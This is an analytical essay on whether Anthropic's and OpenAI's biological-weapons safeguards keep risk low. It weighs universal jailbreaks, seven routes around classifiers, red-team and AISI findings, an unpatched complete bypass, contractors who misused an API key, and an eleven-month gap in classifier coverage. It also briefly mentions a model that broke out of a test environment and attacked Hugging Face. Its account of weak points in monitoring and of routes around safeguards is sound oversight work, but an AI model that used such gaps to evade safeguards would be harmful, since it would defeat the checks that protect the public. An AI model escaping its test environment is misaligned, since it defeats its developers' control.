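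The record has been much better than the estimate. Between May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak for its ASL-3 classifiers. If one had been available one day in ten, and each had lasted six days, four or five should have appeared in those nine months, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 1 per cent. If Anthropic would have noticed only half of them, that chance would still have been only about 10 per cent. It probably would have noticed more than half, because Anthropic defines "publicly known" as something a person could readily find with an internet search.

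Nine months without a public jailbreak is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a rate as high as about three in nine months. At that rate, a public jailbreak would be available about one day in 15 if each lasted six days, or one day in three if each lasted a month. Anthropic therefore has to be confident that it can fix public jailbreaks quickly before it can be confident that attackers will rarely have one to use.

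The past may also be a poor guide to the newer models. In 2025 Anthropic expected few people to look for jailbreaks because its classifiers blocked a narrow range of topics and users with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption. The classifier on Fable 5 was much broader, so many more people had a reason to look for a way past it. Nearly all of them were harmless, but some might publish what they found.

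### Finding and fixing

Anthropic's bug bounty attracts more than 100 active participants a month, and its maximum payment has risen from $26,000 to $45,000. For a jailbreak that takes 50 hours to find, the maximum has gone from $520 to $900 an hour. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its AI Security Institute (AISI) said such programmes could be a useful defence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

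Anthropic learns more from the programme about what cooperative people can find than about what attackers already have. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement and work on accounts that Anthropic can monitor. Someone who wants to use a jailbreak, or who can sell it for more than $45,000, has no reason to join. Anthropic accepts that a higher price elsewhere would undermine the bounty, and it has outside firms look for such sales.

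Those firms search the dark web as well as public sites, and by February 2026 they had found no universal jailbreaks in private spaces. Anthropic conceded that there might have been none, or that the firms might have failed to get into the places where people share them. Offline monitoring could have helped settle which was true, but Anthropic had given it less priority by then.

Testing suggested that Anthropic could repair its safeguards quickly. It trained a new classifier on variations of attacks from the first half of a testing exercise, then tried it on attacks from the second half. The attackers' success rate fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to build and an hour or two to evaluate, although deploying it could take days. Anthropic expected that such adjustments would often take one to ten days, and that fixing more fundamental weaknesses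 would take weeks or months.

Real repairs were slower than Anthropic had hoped, and it did not publish how long they took. CyberScoop reported that one universal jailbreak found by government testers was so severe that Anthropic restructured its entire safeguard architecture instead of patching the flaw. The restructuring is good evidence that Anthropic takes severe weaknesses seriously, but it also means that the methods behind the 40-minute figure do not work on every jailbreak, and the worst ones may be the slowest to fix.

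Slow repair also weakens Anthropic's argument about an attacker who finds a jailbreak alone. In 2025 Anthropic reasoned that such an attacker would get sustained help only by finding the jailbreak well before bounty hunters and other testers did, since it would soon fix anything they reported. If a repair takes two months, an attacker who finds the same jailbreak a month after the testers do still has a month to use it.

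Outsiders have little say in how quickly developers should fix jailbreaks. Gleave's organisation, the non-profit FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release. Drawing on that experience, he writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for updating safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act.

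### Seven other routes

In February Anthropic listed seven other ways in which an attacker might get the help. The attacker could find a private universal jailbreak or obtain one from someone else. They could misuse a trusted customer's exemption, steal the model weights, or use a stolen copy that someone else had made available. They could also ask about apparently harmless topics and put the answers together. Anthropic redacted the seventh.

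It had sensible reasons for thinking most of these unlikely. Anyone selling a jailbreak would need buyers who would not report it for the bounty, and buying one could draw attention to the attacker. Most people cannot steal model weights from a well-defended company. A thief who released stolen weights widely would have to do so without Anthropic noticing and getting the copy taken down.

But Anthropic was less confident in February 2026 than it had been in 2025. In 2025 it thought it unlikely that an attacker would find a universal jailbreak alone. In 2026 it called this "plausible", though it added that extensive testing had found only a limited number of these jailbreaks and that most seemed to make the answers significantly worse. It called the misuse of an exemption "unlikely" in 2025 and "unlikely, though not implausible" in 2026, when it also expected to grant more exemptions over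 time.

A rough calculation suggests that dishonest staff are a small part of the exemption problem. One life sciences company can have 10,000 exempt users. At the rates the GovAI report estimates for science and engineering graduates, one of those users would try to make a virus every 1,700 to 3,300 years. Those rates may be too low for people who already have the skills and equipment. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who would have passed almost any vetting.

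Stolen access is a larger concern. If thieves broke into one exempt account in 1,000 each year, they would get into ten a year. They would still have to realise that the accounts were exempt, and one of them would have to want a biological weapon or sell the access to someone who did. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions in large organisations only to individuals who need them, rather than to everyone, which leaves fewer exempt accounts to steal. Its version for the US government has no such limit, and millions of people hold the necessary clearances, but they can reach it only from isolated and accredited networks.

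Harmless-looking questions are hard to assess because an attacker's can look the same as a legitimate researcher's. Anthropic wrote in its explanation of Fable 5's safeguards that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. NDTV describes a request that Anthropic's systems blocked, for help with a grant application to study changes that could make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The work could have led to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The block shows that the classifiers catch some ambiguous requests, but Anthropic cannot know how many others were answered because they looked more innocent.

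An attacker needs only one route to work, so the chance that at least one of seven unlikely routes works can be fairly high. The table below assumes that the routes are independent and equally likely to give a serious attacker sustained help. The death figures are for the capable model in the earlier example, with two attempts a year, an uplift of one percentage point and a million deaths from a successful attack.

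| Chance by each route | Chance by at least one of seven | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 1,400 |
| 5% | 30% | 6,000 |
| 10% | 52% | 10,400 |

People commonly call all three chances in the first column "unlikely". Anthropic gave no probability for any of the routes and did not estimate the total.

For novices, the real total is probably lower than the table suggests, because they can hardly use several of the routes. A person who needs a chatbot's help with undergraduate biology is not going to steal model weights, for example. The routes also overlap, since finding a private jailbreak and buying one both require that one exists. The total could be as low as the chance by the likeliest route, if the same few attackers could use every route, or as high as the sum of all seven, if each route suited different attackers. Even without exact figures, Anthropic could make its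 conclusion much easier to judge by saying which routes it thinks account for most of the total.

The argument also requires the list of published routes to be complete. thezvi suspects that many people who get past the classifiers will do so by avoiding them entirely rather than by using a jailbreak. The published routes don't include platforms that run without classifiers, such as the contractor platforms that The Next Web reported on.

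### Government testers find more

How rare universal jailbreaks seem to be depends on who looks for them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes universal jailbreaks that government testers found and the company then used to improve its defences. According to thezvi, the August 2026 Risk Report shows that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. If 100 bounty hunters a month miss jailbreaks that one government team can find, the small number they report is weak evidence that few exist.

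Anthropic could reply that AISI's staff are specialists with skills no novice has. They also have access that other attackers lack. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic credits deeper access to its systems with helping government testers find more sophisticated weaknesses. Even for AISI, the work seems to be getting harder. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) says that AISI found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but that universal jailbreaks were taking longer to find.

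This reply is fair if the attacker is a novice working alone. It is much less convincing for a state weapons programme, which could hire people as skilled as AISI's. Even AISI's results may understate what such a programme could do, since thezvi doubts that AISI has come close to the limit of what is possible. The gap in skill may also shrink. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If tools like that became widely available, an attacker would no longer need the skills of the four people in 339 who could do the work by hand.

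Anthropic plans to improve its own testing until it is better at finding potential jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. That target made sense when the bounty was the toughest regular test of the classifiers. Now that AISI finds so much more than the bounty participants do, Anthropic's testers could meet the target and still miss jailbreaks that a government team would find.

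## The argument that the safeguards meet a set standard

OpenAI does not give its models an overall risk verdict. It decides in advance that a dangerous model needs strong safeguards, and before each release it checks whether the model has them. Its reasoning has five steps:

1. The model has reached a capability threshold, or may have reached it.
2. OpenAI's rules require such a model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.
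3. OpenAI has built and tested safeguards against the ways it expects people to cause that harm.
4. A group of reviewers has found the safeguards sufficient.
5. The remaining risk is therefore acceptable, and OpenAI can release the model.

The reviewers can know about a gap and still find the safeguards sufficient, so OpenAI can admit the gap without contradicting itself. But their finding shows low risk only if their standard is strict enough that safeguards meeting it keep the risk low.

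### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To decide whether a model is High in biology, OpenAI compares the help it gives novices with the help they could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, a model can count as High even if a rival's model already offers the same help.

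A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could make a regulated or novel threat without human intervention once connected to the right equipment. For a Critical model, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

To show that safeguards are sufficient, staff list the plausible ways the harm could happen and match safeguards to each. They also choose a way to measure how well each safeguard works and set a minimum result. OpenAI suggests measuring how much effort red teamers need to succeed, how common jailbreaks were in earlier products, and how long staff take to fix a new one. All of this goes into a Safeguards Report, where staff should also admit weaknesses by describing the remaining risk and any notable limitations of the evidence.

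OpenAI doesn't define "sufficiently" by a probability or death toll. The reviewers weigh the model's capabilities, the threat model, the measured strength of the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. The same safeguards could therefore be insufficient for the first High model on the market but sufficient for the tenth. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparable model with weaker protection. It must then announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

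The 2025 version of the framework dropped the levels "low" and "medium", which OpenAI said had played no part in how it operated. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, reviewers recommend whether a model is "safe enough to deploy", so a model could pass even if few people would call its risk low.

The reviewers are the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders whom the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. Leadership can also decide without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The group's approval is therefore weaker evidence than an independent regulator's would be, though these arrangements don't show that the group is biased.

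Other developers' policies have a similar structure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities arrive before the right safeguards, and plans for internal and external oversight. Google DeepMind's critical capability levels work much like OpenAI's High threshold, so its conclusions also depend on how strict the standard for safeguards is.

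### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI first applied the standard to a model it treated as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. In OpenAI's tests, the fast classifier caught 96 per cent of biology-related content, just above the company's minimum of 95 per cent. The slower reasoning model caught 84 per cent of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult set, which included jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version. About a third of the content it flagged was harmless.

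If these rates apply to the same difficult prompts and the layers fail independently, the two monitors would catch about 80 per cent of dangerous answers. The model was trained to respond safely and did so about 88 per cent of the time, so about 2.4 per cent of dangerous requests would still get a dangerous answer. The figure for ordinary traffic is probably lower, because these prompts were unusually hard. For someone with a universal jailbreak, it could be far higher.

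The public system card does not explain why 95 per cent was the right minimum for the fast classifier, and it gives no minimum for the reasoning model. The internal Safeguards Report may include this information, but outsiders cannot check it.

People also attacked the whole system. Sixteen red teamers with relevant PhDs made 179 submissions, of which 16 scored above OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. For each of those 16, OpenAI either fixed the weakness or decided on review that the content was allowed. UK AISI found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI patched all seven, but AISI had yet to test the updated system when the card came out. FAR.AI found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours and warned that the safeguards relied heavily on one kind of monitoring. It still thought the agent was more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models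 it had tested.

OpenAI acknowledged that someone might discover a universal jailbreak after release, but concluded, "We believe this risk to be sufficiently minimized". Its main reasons were that such jailbreaks would be hard to find, that people who tried might lose their accounts, and that OpenAI expected to find and fix any that became public. This argument is similar to Anthropic's argument that attackers rarely get sustained help, and both are weaker when jailbreaks stay private or repairs are slow.

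OpenAI did test whether attackers would lose their accounts. It sent two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process, which referred every active red teamer for human review, and staff banned them all. That is a good result, but red teamers ask dangerous questions all day, and an attacker who asked only a few each week would be harder to spot.

OpenAI did use the word "low" for one of the remaining dangers, which was that a user might piece together harmful information from separate, innocent-looking answers. Its evidence was a trial in which people with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology took hour-long quizzes about two known agents.

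| Quiz | Average score without ChatGPT agent | Average score with ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin, a plant toxin | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Anthrax | 37.8% | 36.9% |

The trial is reasonable evidence against a large benefit within an hour, although the margins of error on the first quiz allow for a gain of about 15 percentage points. The larger problem is that in OpenAI's threat model, an attacker uses the model for weeks or months, and an hour-long quiz cannot measure how much someone could piece together in that time.

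### GPT-5 and an unfinished repair

Three weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5, whose reasoning version it also treated as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the monitors' earlier test results because the company reused the monitors without retesting them. Skipping new tests was reasonable up to a point, but the monitors now had to judge answers from a different model, which might word dangerous material differently.

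OpenAI had new evidence on how the safeguards performed together. Nineteen red teamers with PhDs in biology spent about 380 hours attacking the model and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Only three produced specific information that OpenAI thought an attacker could put to practical use, and it said the monitor would have blocked all three. On Gray Swan, a platform where people compete to break AI safeguards, participants made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 good jailbreak reports. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that the monitor would have stopped 58, and that the graders had wrongly marked the other two as harmful.

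One of UK AISI's jailbreaks went further and evaded every layer. OpenAI wrote that it "is being patched", so it found the safeguards sufficient while knowing of a complete bypass that it had not finished fixing. It repeated its earlier conclusion about ChatGPT agent almost word for word, but now called the risk sufficiently minimised "under our Preparedness Framework", which makes it clearer that the finding is about compliance with OpenAI's own rules.

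OpenAI argued that anyone developing this jailbreak would have triggered many warnings and eventually a ban. That is a fair reason to think few attackers would discover it unnoticed. But it would not stop someone who got the finished method from another person and so avoided the failed attempts that trigger warnings. AISI had good reason to keep the method private, so this gap may have added very little risk. OpenAI did not state in the public card how long it would have tolerated the gap.

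Bans are also harder to enforce when other companies build products on GPT-5, because OpenAI may not know whether a dangerous request came from the developer or a customer. OpenAI offered developers a way to identify individual users, and planned to recommend it after repeated harmful requests. It listed the enforcement problem as a remaining risk and said its red teaming had validated its approach. It also repeated that the risk from gradually assembled information was "low", citing the novice trial. The GPT-5 card's account of safeguard testing includes no new trial of that kind.

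### What users later obtained

In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that some ChatGPT users had obtained dangerous answers after GPT-5's release. According to Business Today's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model*, OpenAI's safeguards blocked most of the requests about biological weapons and how to make poisons, but some users received step-by-step answers that a person with high-school biology could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts. It reportedly could not make the safeguards much stricter without blocking health researchers, scientists and academics.

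The published test results showed that some failures were almost certain. At a miss rate of 2.4 per cent, 240 of every 10,000 dangerous requests would get through. The reviewers presumably knew this, so the Journal's findings don't prove they made a mistake. An answer that a beginner can follow may still contain errors, and someone with a few answers is still far from having a working weapon.

The findings count against OpenAI's strongest claim, made in both system cards, that with the safeguards in place users "cannot cause severe harm" through the routes in its threat model. That claim relied on robustness, meaning that users could not get the dangerous help. OpenAI also claimed that enforcement would catch anyone who did get help before the misuse led to severe harm. The suspensions are some evidence for this second claim, but a suspended user keeps the answers, and OpenAI can suspend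 only the people it notices. Judging whether enforcement worked would require knowing how many answers each user received and how soon OpenAI acted, and Business Today's account gives neither figure.

OpenAI's explanation also casts doubt on one reason it gave in 2025. It had argued that unclear policy boundaries were an acceptable risk because its rules were cautious and more likely to block harmless questions than to let dangerous ones through. But rules can often block harmless questions and still often let dangerous ones through. If OpenAI could not tighten the safeguards because doing so would hinder researchers, then "sufficient" partly reflected how much inconvenience it was willing to impose on them. That may be a sensible compromise, but it is a judgement about benefits, and people who bear the risk might weigh those benefits against it differently.

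OpenAI's framework requires it to review whether its safeguards are sufficient if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. Dangerous answers reaching beginners would seem to be such evidence, unless OpenAI had expected them. If it had, the claim that users "cannot" cause severe harm should have been qualified from the start.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers two models, Astra and Sol. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's determination that both meet "the High threshold for Biological and Chemical capabilities" and the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had applied "our strongest safeguards yet". It also disclosed that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects, and that it had adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. "Strongest yet" is a comparison with OpenAI's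 earlier safeguards, so it does not show that the current ones have kept up with the models or with attackers.

An outside test before release found a more specific problem. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a version of Astra with the biological classifiers switched off, so that only the model's own training protected it. An early variant refused few of the test requests for help evading screening. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The new variant refused all of these requests. Versions with the full safeguards had refused them throughout.

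The layers therefore worked as OpenAI intended, because the classifiers made up for a failure in the model's training. But testing only the complete product would have produced a perfect result and would not have revealed the failure. Astra's protection on this task depended almost entirely on the classifiers, so a gap in them would have been much more serious than usual. The repair is encouraging, but a perfect score is weaker evidence once a developer knows which test its model failed. OpenAI might have restored the model's caution only on requests like those in the test.

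thezvi doubted that the models had reached Critical in biology but was not confident that they hadn't. If they had, OpenAI would have needed to meet a stricter standard, so the argument can also go wrong at its first step.

### What passing would have to show

A developer could derive its standard from a limit on risk. Suppose OpenAI decided that a model may add no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe each year. If there are two serious attempts a year, and sustained help from the model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, OpenAI could allow at most 1 attacker in 200 to get that help. It would then need about 600 realistic attackers to try and fail to get that help to be 95 per cent confident of meeting the limit.

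The GPT-5 tests were much smaller. Even if all 19 expert red teamers would have failed against the full system, the true success rate for similar people could be as high as 15 per cent. Under the same assumptions, the yearly chance of catastrophe could then be as high as about 1 in 340, nearly thirty times the limit. The actual risk may be far below this, because the red teamers had PhDs and most novices would be less successful. But the red teamers spent an average of only 20 hours each, while the contestants who answered all eight of Anthropic's questions needed at least 33 hours, and a real attacker could continue for months.

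Requiring a classifier to catch a set percentage of content is even further from setting a limit on risk. A classifier that caught 94 per cent of biology-related content would fall below OpenAI's minimum, but the risk would hardly change. One that caught 99 per cent would easily meet the minimum but might still be useless against a universal jailbreak. So whether a developer meets its own standard doesn't establish whether the risk is low.

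OpenAI's definition of severe harm adds to the difficulty because it has no upper limit. It covers both an attack that kills 5,000 people and a pandemic that kills 5 million. Safeguards that are adequate for the first could be far too weak for the second, and a single finding that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm does not distinguish between the two.

A standard can also cover only the routes its writers know about. OpenAI asks its staff to address "all plausible known vectors". It said its protections for ChatGPT agent covered 100 per cent of production traffic. That claim does not cover use outside the product, such as on contractor platforms like those where Anthropic's classifiers were missing.

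### The case for deciding in advance

A developer that judges each model afresh, with the finished model waiting for release, has strong commercial reasons to decide that a particular gap is harmless. A preset standard makes that harder, because the developer must either follow it or be seen to change it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends setting risk thresholds and the response to each in advance, and being prepared to pause if the safeguards are not ready. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) argues that developers should not "wait and see" whether a biological attack happens before deciding how much protection is enough.

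Events in August 2026 suggest that following such rules can delay a company's work and require more computing. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, then in development, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company paused internal work involving Astra until that work met stricter security controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run. Its expanded monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. A company that did not take its framework seriously would have had little reason to accept these delays and the extra computing.

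The threshold was one cause, but OpenAI was also under pressure to respond after one of its models recently broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is hard to know whether the company would have paused as much without that incident.

OpenAI had also set the threshold without specifying which safeguards would be enough to meet it. In 2025 it wrote that it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before reaching that level. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reports that Astra was the first model to trigger these tougher requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company restarted the large training run on 28 August, after it put new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI therefore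 wrote important parts of the standard in the same month it needed to meet them. The new requirements may well have been good, but they lacked the protection from commercial pressure that an advance commitment is supposed to give.

The standard for High capability in biology has the same weakness in a milder form. OpenAI cannot easily ignore the requirement for safeguards, and has repeatedly applied it before being certain that a model had crossed the threshold. But OpenAI decides what "sufficiently" means separately for each release, so this part of the standard depends on the case-by-case judgement that the standard was meant to restrain. If OpenAI committed in advance to a maximum repair time, or to the amount of testing a model must withstand, outsiders could see when it had relaxed the standard.

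### From a framework to safety cases

OpenAI has begun to ask for fuller arguments. A framework sets rules for a whole company, whereas a safety case covers a particular system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers could use safety cases to explain how they have followed their frameworks, including the more subjective parts. In OpenAI's framework, the most obvious subjective part is the word "sufficiently".

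In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI said it had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards.

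This is stronger than a single check before release, and the delay suggests that the reviews can affect what OpenAI does. But the September guidelines concern models that act against their developers' wishes during training. Even a convincing case that a model cannot escape from a research computer would not show that a novice cannot get dangerous answers from ChatGPT. OpenAI would need a separate argument to show that, with evidence about attackers, jailbreaks and repair times.

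In November OpenAI also asked whether the combined protections at each stage were "sufficient", the word its framework uses, for the model's capabilities and access. Outside organisations will examine some of the evidence, but the first four to work inside the company will concentrate on alignment and monitoring, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. SecureBio and government testers can report weaknesses in the biological safeguards, but OpenAI decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

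## What a gap discovered later does to the verdict

OpenAI knew about the unfinished GPT-5 repair when it judged its safeguards sufficient, so it could take that gap into account. Anthropic did not know about the missing classifiers on its contractor platforms when it rated the risk from known weapons "very low" in February 2026. Discovering such a gap later raises the questions of how much harm it did, whether the earlier verdict was right, and how likely it is that other gaps remain. Each question requires different evidence, and learning that the gap did little harm helps little in answering the other two.

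### Eleven months without classifiers

AI developers pay people to talk to their models and compare the answers, then use the results in training. Many of those who do this for Anthropic work for outside vendors. In its account of the August 2026 Risk Report, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on any of this human feedback traffic from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with them, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models, rather than just rate a fixed set of answers.

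That is an average of about 2,660 exchanges per person. Someone who needed 50 answers for a weapons project could have got them in less than 2 per cent of an average worker's exchanges.

The cause was a flag, a setting attached to the traffic, that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have passed suspicious exchanges to reviewers. A contractor who asked for help with a weapon would have received an answer without anyone at Anthropic being alerted. The raw transcripts survived, but the company could search them only once it knew there was a reason to.

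Anthropic left the vetting of these workers to the vendors. It wrote that many vendors lacked screening "capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", the novices in its known-weapons scenario. It acknowledged in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Red teamers are paid to ask dangerous questions, so the job would have given an attacker both access and an excuse for asking them.

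### The contractors who obtained an API key

The outside tip Anthropic received in April 2026 concerned the same platforms. Some people working for data-labelling vendors had found a flaw that gave them an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly, and had used it to reach models that were not part of their jobs. One was Claude Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models. They had this access for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks they could use Mythos Preview with no biological classifiers blocking content. According to The Next Web, nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks.

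This incident involved far fewer people than the one with the missing classifiers, but they had already broken the rules and had a much stronger model. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. thezvi agreed that biological weapons were an unlikely motive and worried mainly about distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another.

Anthropic learned about the access because somebody told it, and cut it off within 90 minutes. That was fast, but an attacker can use a gap until the developer has both noticed it and responded. If the route was open for three weeks, those 90 minutes were about 0.3 per cent of the exposure, and the rest came before Anthropic knew about it.

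### Searching 133 million exchanges

To find out whether anyone had misused the platforms while the classifiers were off, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during that period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Who produced the transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | Not reported |
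| Contractors in red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts, though a handful of the conversations had both good and harmful potential uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

Staff read all 62, so the result for those is solid. The red-teaming result is much weaker. Finding nothing concerning in a random sample of 30 is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with up to about 34 concerning transcripts among the 378, or roughly 9 per cent.

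The sample was even less useful than that suggests, because random sampling works well for estimating how common something is but can easily miss a rare event. If exactly one of the 378 transcripts came from a real attacker, staff had a 30 in 378 chance, or 8 per cent, of picking it. If five came from real attackers, staff would still have missed all five about two times in three.

It is hard to see why Anthropic stopped at 30. At ten minutes each, the other 348 would have taken about 58 hours to read. By Anthropic's own account, an attacker could have got in through red-teaming work.

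Even reading all the conversations would not have settled whether a red teamer or an attacker wrote each one. A good red teamer writes what an attacker would write, so the text may look the same. Staff would need to know what each person had been asked to test, and whether anyone kept collecting answers after showing that the model would give them.

### What the model may have missed

Staff could read only the transcripts Sonnet 5 flagged, and press accounts of the review don't give its miss rate. The table below shows why that rate matters. It gives the largest number of concerning transcripts that could have existed, at 95 per cent confidence, given that staff found none. It assumes that staff would recognise any concerning transcript they read, and it leaves out red-teaming and Anthropic's own teams.

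| Share of concerning transcripts the model flags | Most there could have been |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 13 |
| 10% | 28 |

These limits assume that each miss is independent of the others. An attacker who presented a whole project as ordinary research might get every part of it past the model for the same reason. RAND argues that developers and governments need systems that can detect activity that looks harmless piece by piece but is a clear warning when viewed together. A search that flags individual transcripts can easily miss that kind of pattern. It also isn't very reassuring that most of the conversations were short, because an attacker could ask 50 questions in 50 short conversations. The number of worrying questions per person would be more informative than the length of each conversation.

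Anthropic could estimate the miss rate from its own records. It knows which red-teaming exercises involved dangerous biological questions, so it could check how many of those transcripts the model flagged.

Anthropic had a check of this kind when it searched for a different failure. During some cybersecurity tests, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic scanned transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan picked out. The search found all four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

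Finding four out of four incidents is encouraging, but at 95 per cent confidence the result is also consistent with a method that finds only about half of them. Biological misuse is probably harder to find, because a carefully disguised biology question may leave nothing as distinctive in the transcript as the web addresses left by an internet connection.

### When finding nothing is evidence

With the flag on, nothing the contractors did could have set off an alert, so eleven months without one told Anthropic nothing about misuse.

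The later review provided evidence, but how much depends on its miss rate. Suppose that before the review there was a 1 in 500 chance that one of the workers was using the platform for a biological weapon. If the review would have caught half of such cases, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1 in 1,000. If it would have caught nine in ten, the chance falls to about 1 in 5,000.

The starting figure of 1 in 500 is a guess, but it fits the rates the GovAI report estimates for science and engineering graduates. At those rates, the chance that at least one of 50,000 people would try to make a virus within eleven months is between about 1 in 730 and 1 in 360. So the best reason to think the gap did no harm is that very few people want to make a virus. The review adds moderate support for that conclusion.

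The GovAI rates do not cover someone who took the job to misuse the model. That person would have had to know or guess that the classifiers were off, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that outsiders did. But any worker who asked a dangerous question and got an answer could have realized they were off and told others.

The weakness of Anthropic's 2025 models is only partly reassuring here, because the missing classifiers were meant mainly to stop novices, and many vendors could not have screened novices out. Anyone who obtained answers while the gap was open would still have them after it closed. Anthropic is probably right that no harm resulted, but the evidence allows about as strong a conclusion as that harm was "very unlikely".

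### Five cases that monitoring did catch

Anthropic's findings from its ordinary platforms show why the conversations that staff judged to have both good and harmful uses are difficult to interpret. Five of the case studies in its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), involve people using Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026).

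The most widely reported case was the blocked grant application for work on making a virus spread more easily. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) identifies the virus as chikungunya, which is carried by mosquitoes and causes fever and severe pain. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* (2026) reports that Anthropic became more suspicious because the application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

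That is a fair reason for concern, but it doesn't establish what the researchers wanted. Armies have ordinary medical reasons to study mosquito-borne diseases, since soldiers catch them. Anthropic had the request and the institution's name but could not tell whether this was weapons research. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation" and said that nobody announces a plan to kill everybody.

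Some requests are blunter. Capital FM reports that, two days before Anthropic published its cases, Google described a person who had tried to get its Gemini model to produce a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement, quoted in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (Zimmermann, 2026), that no company had yet publicly shared evidence of potential misuse for biological weapons. But even a request this direct could come from someone curious about what the model would do.

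If the chikungunya request had been made on a contractor platform during the gap, the classifiers would not have blocked it and nobody would have received an alert. If Sonnet 5 had flagged it a year later, staff might well have put it with the handful of ambiguous conversations, because it was information about the institution that made the request more worrying. A finding of "no clearly concerning misuse" could therefore apply to a set of transcripts that included a similar request.

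Anthropic has also tried searching by who is asking. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026) quotes the company's account of searching 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions. The search found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for harm. A similar search of the contractor platforms could start with workers who had biological training, or who asked about biology when their assignment was something else. It might find people whose messages looked innocent one at a time, though it would still leave questions about their intent.

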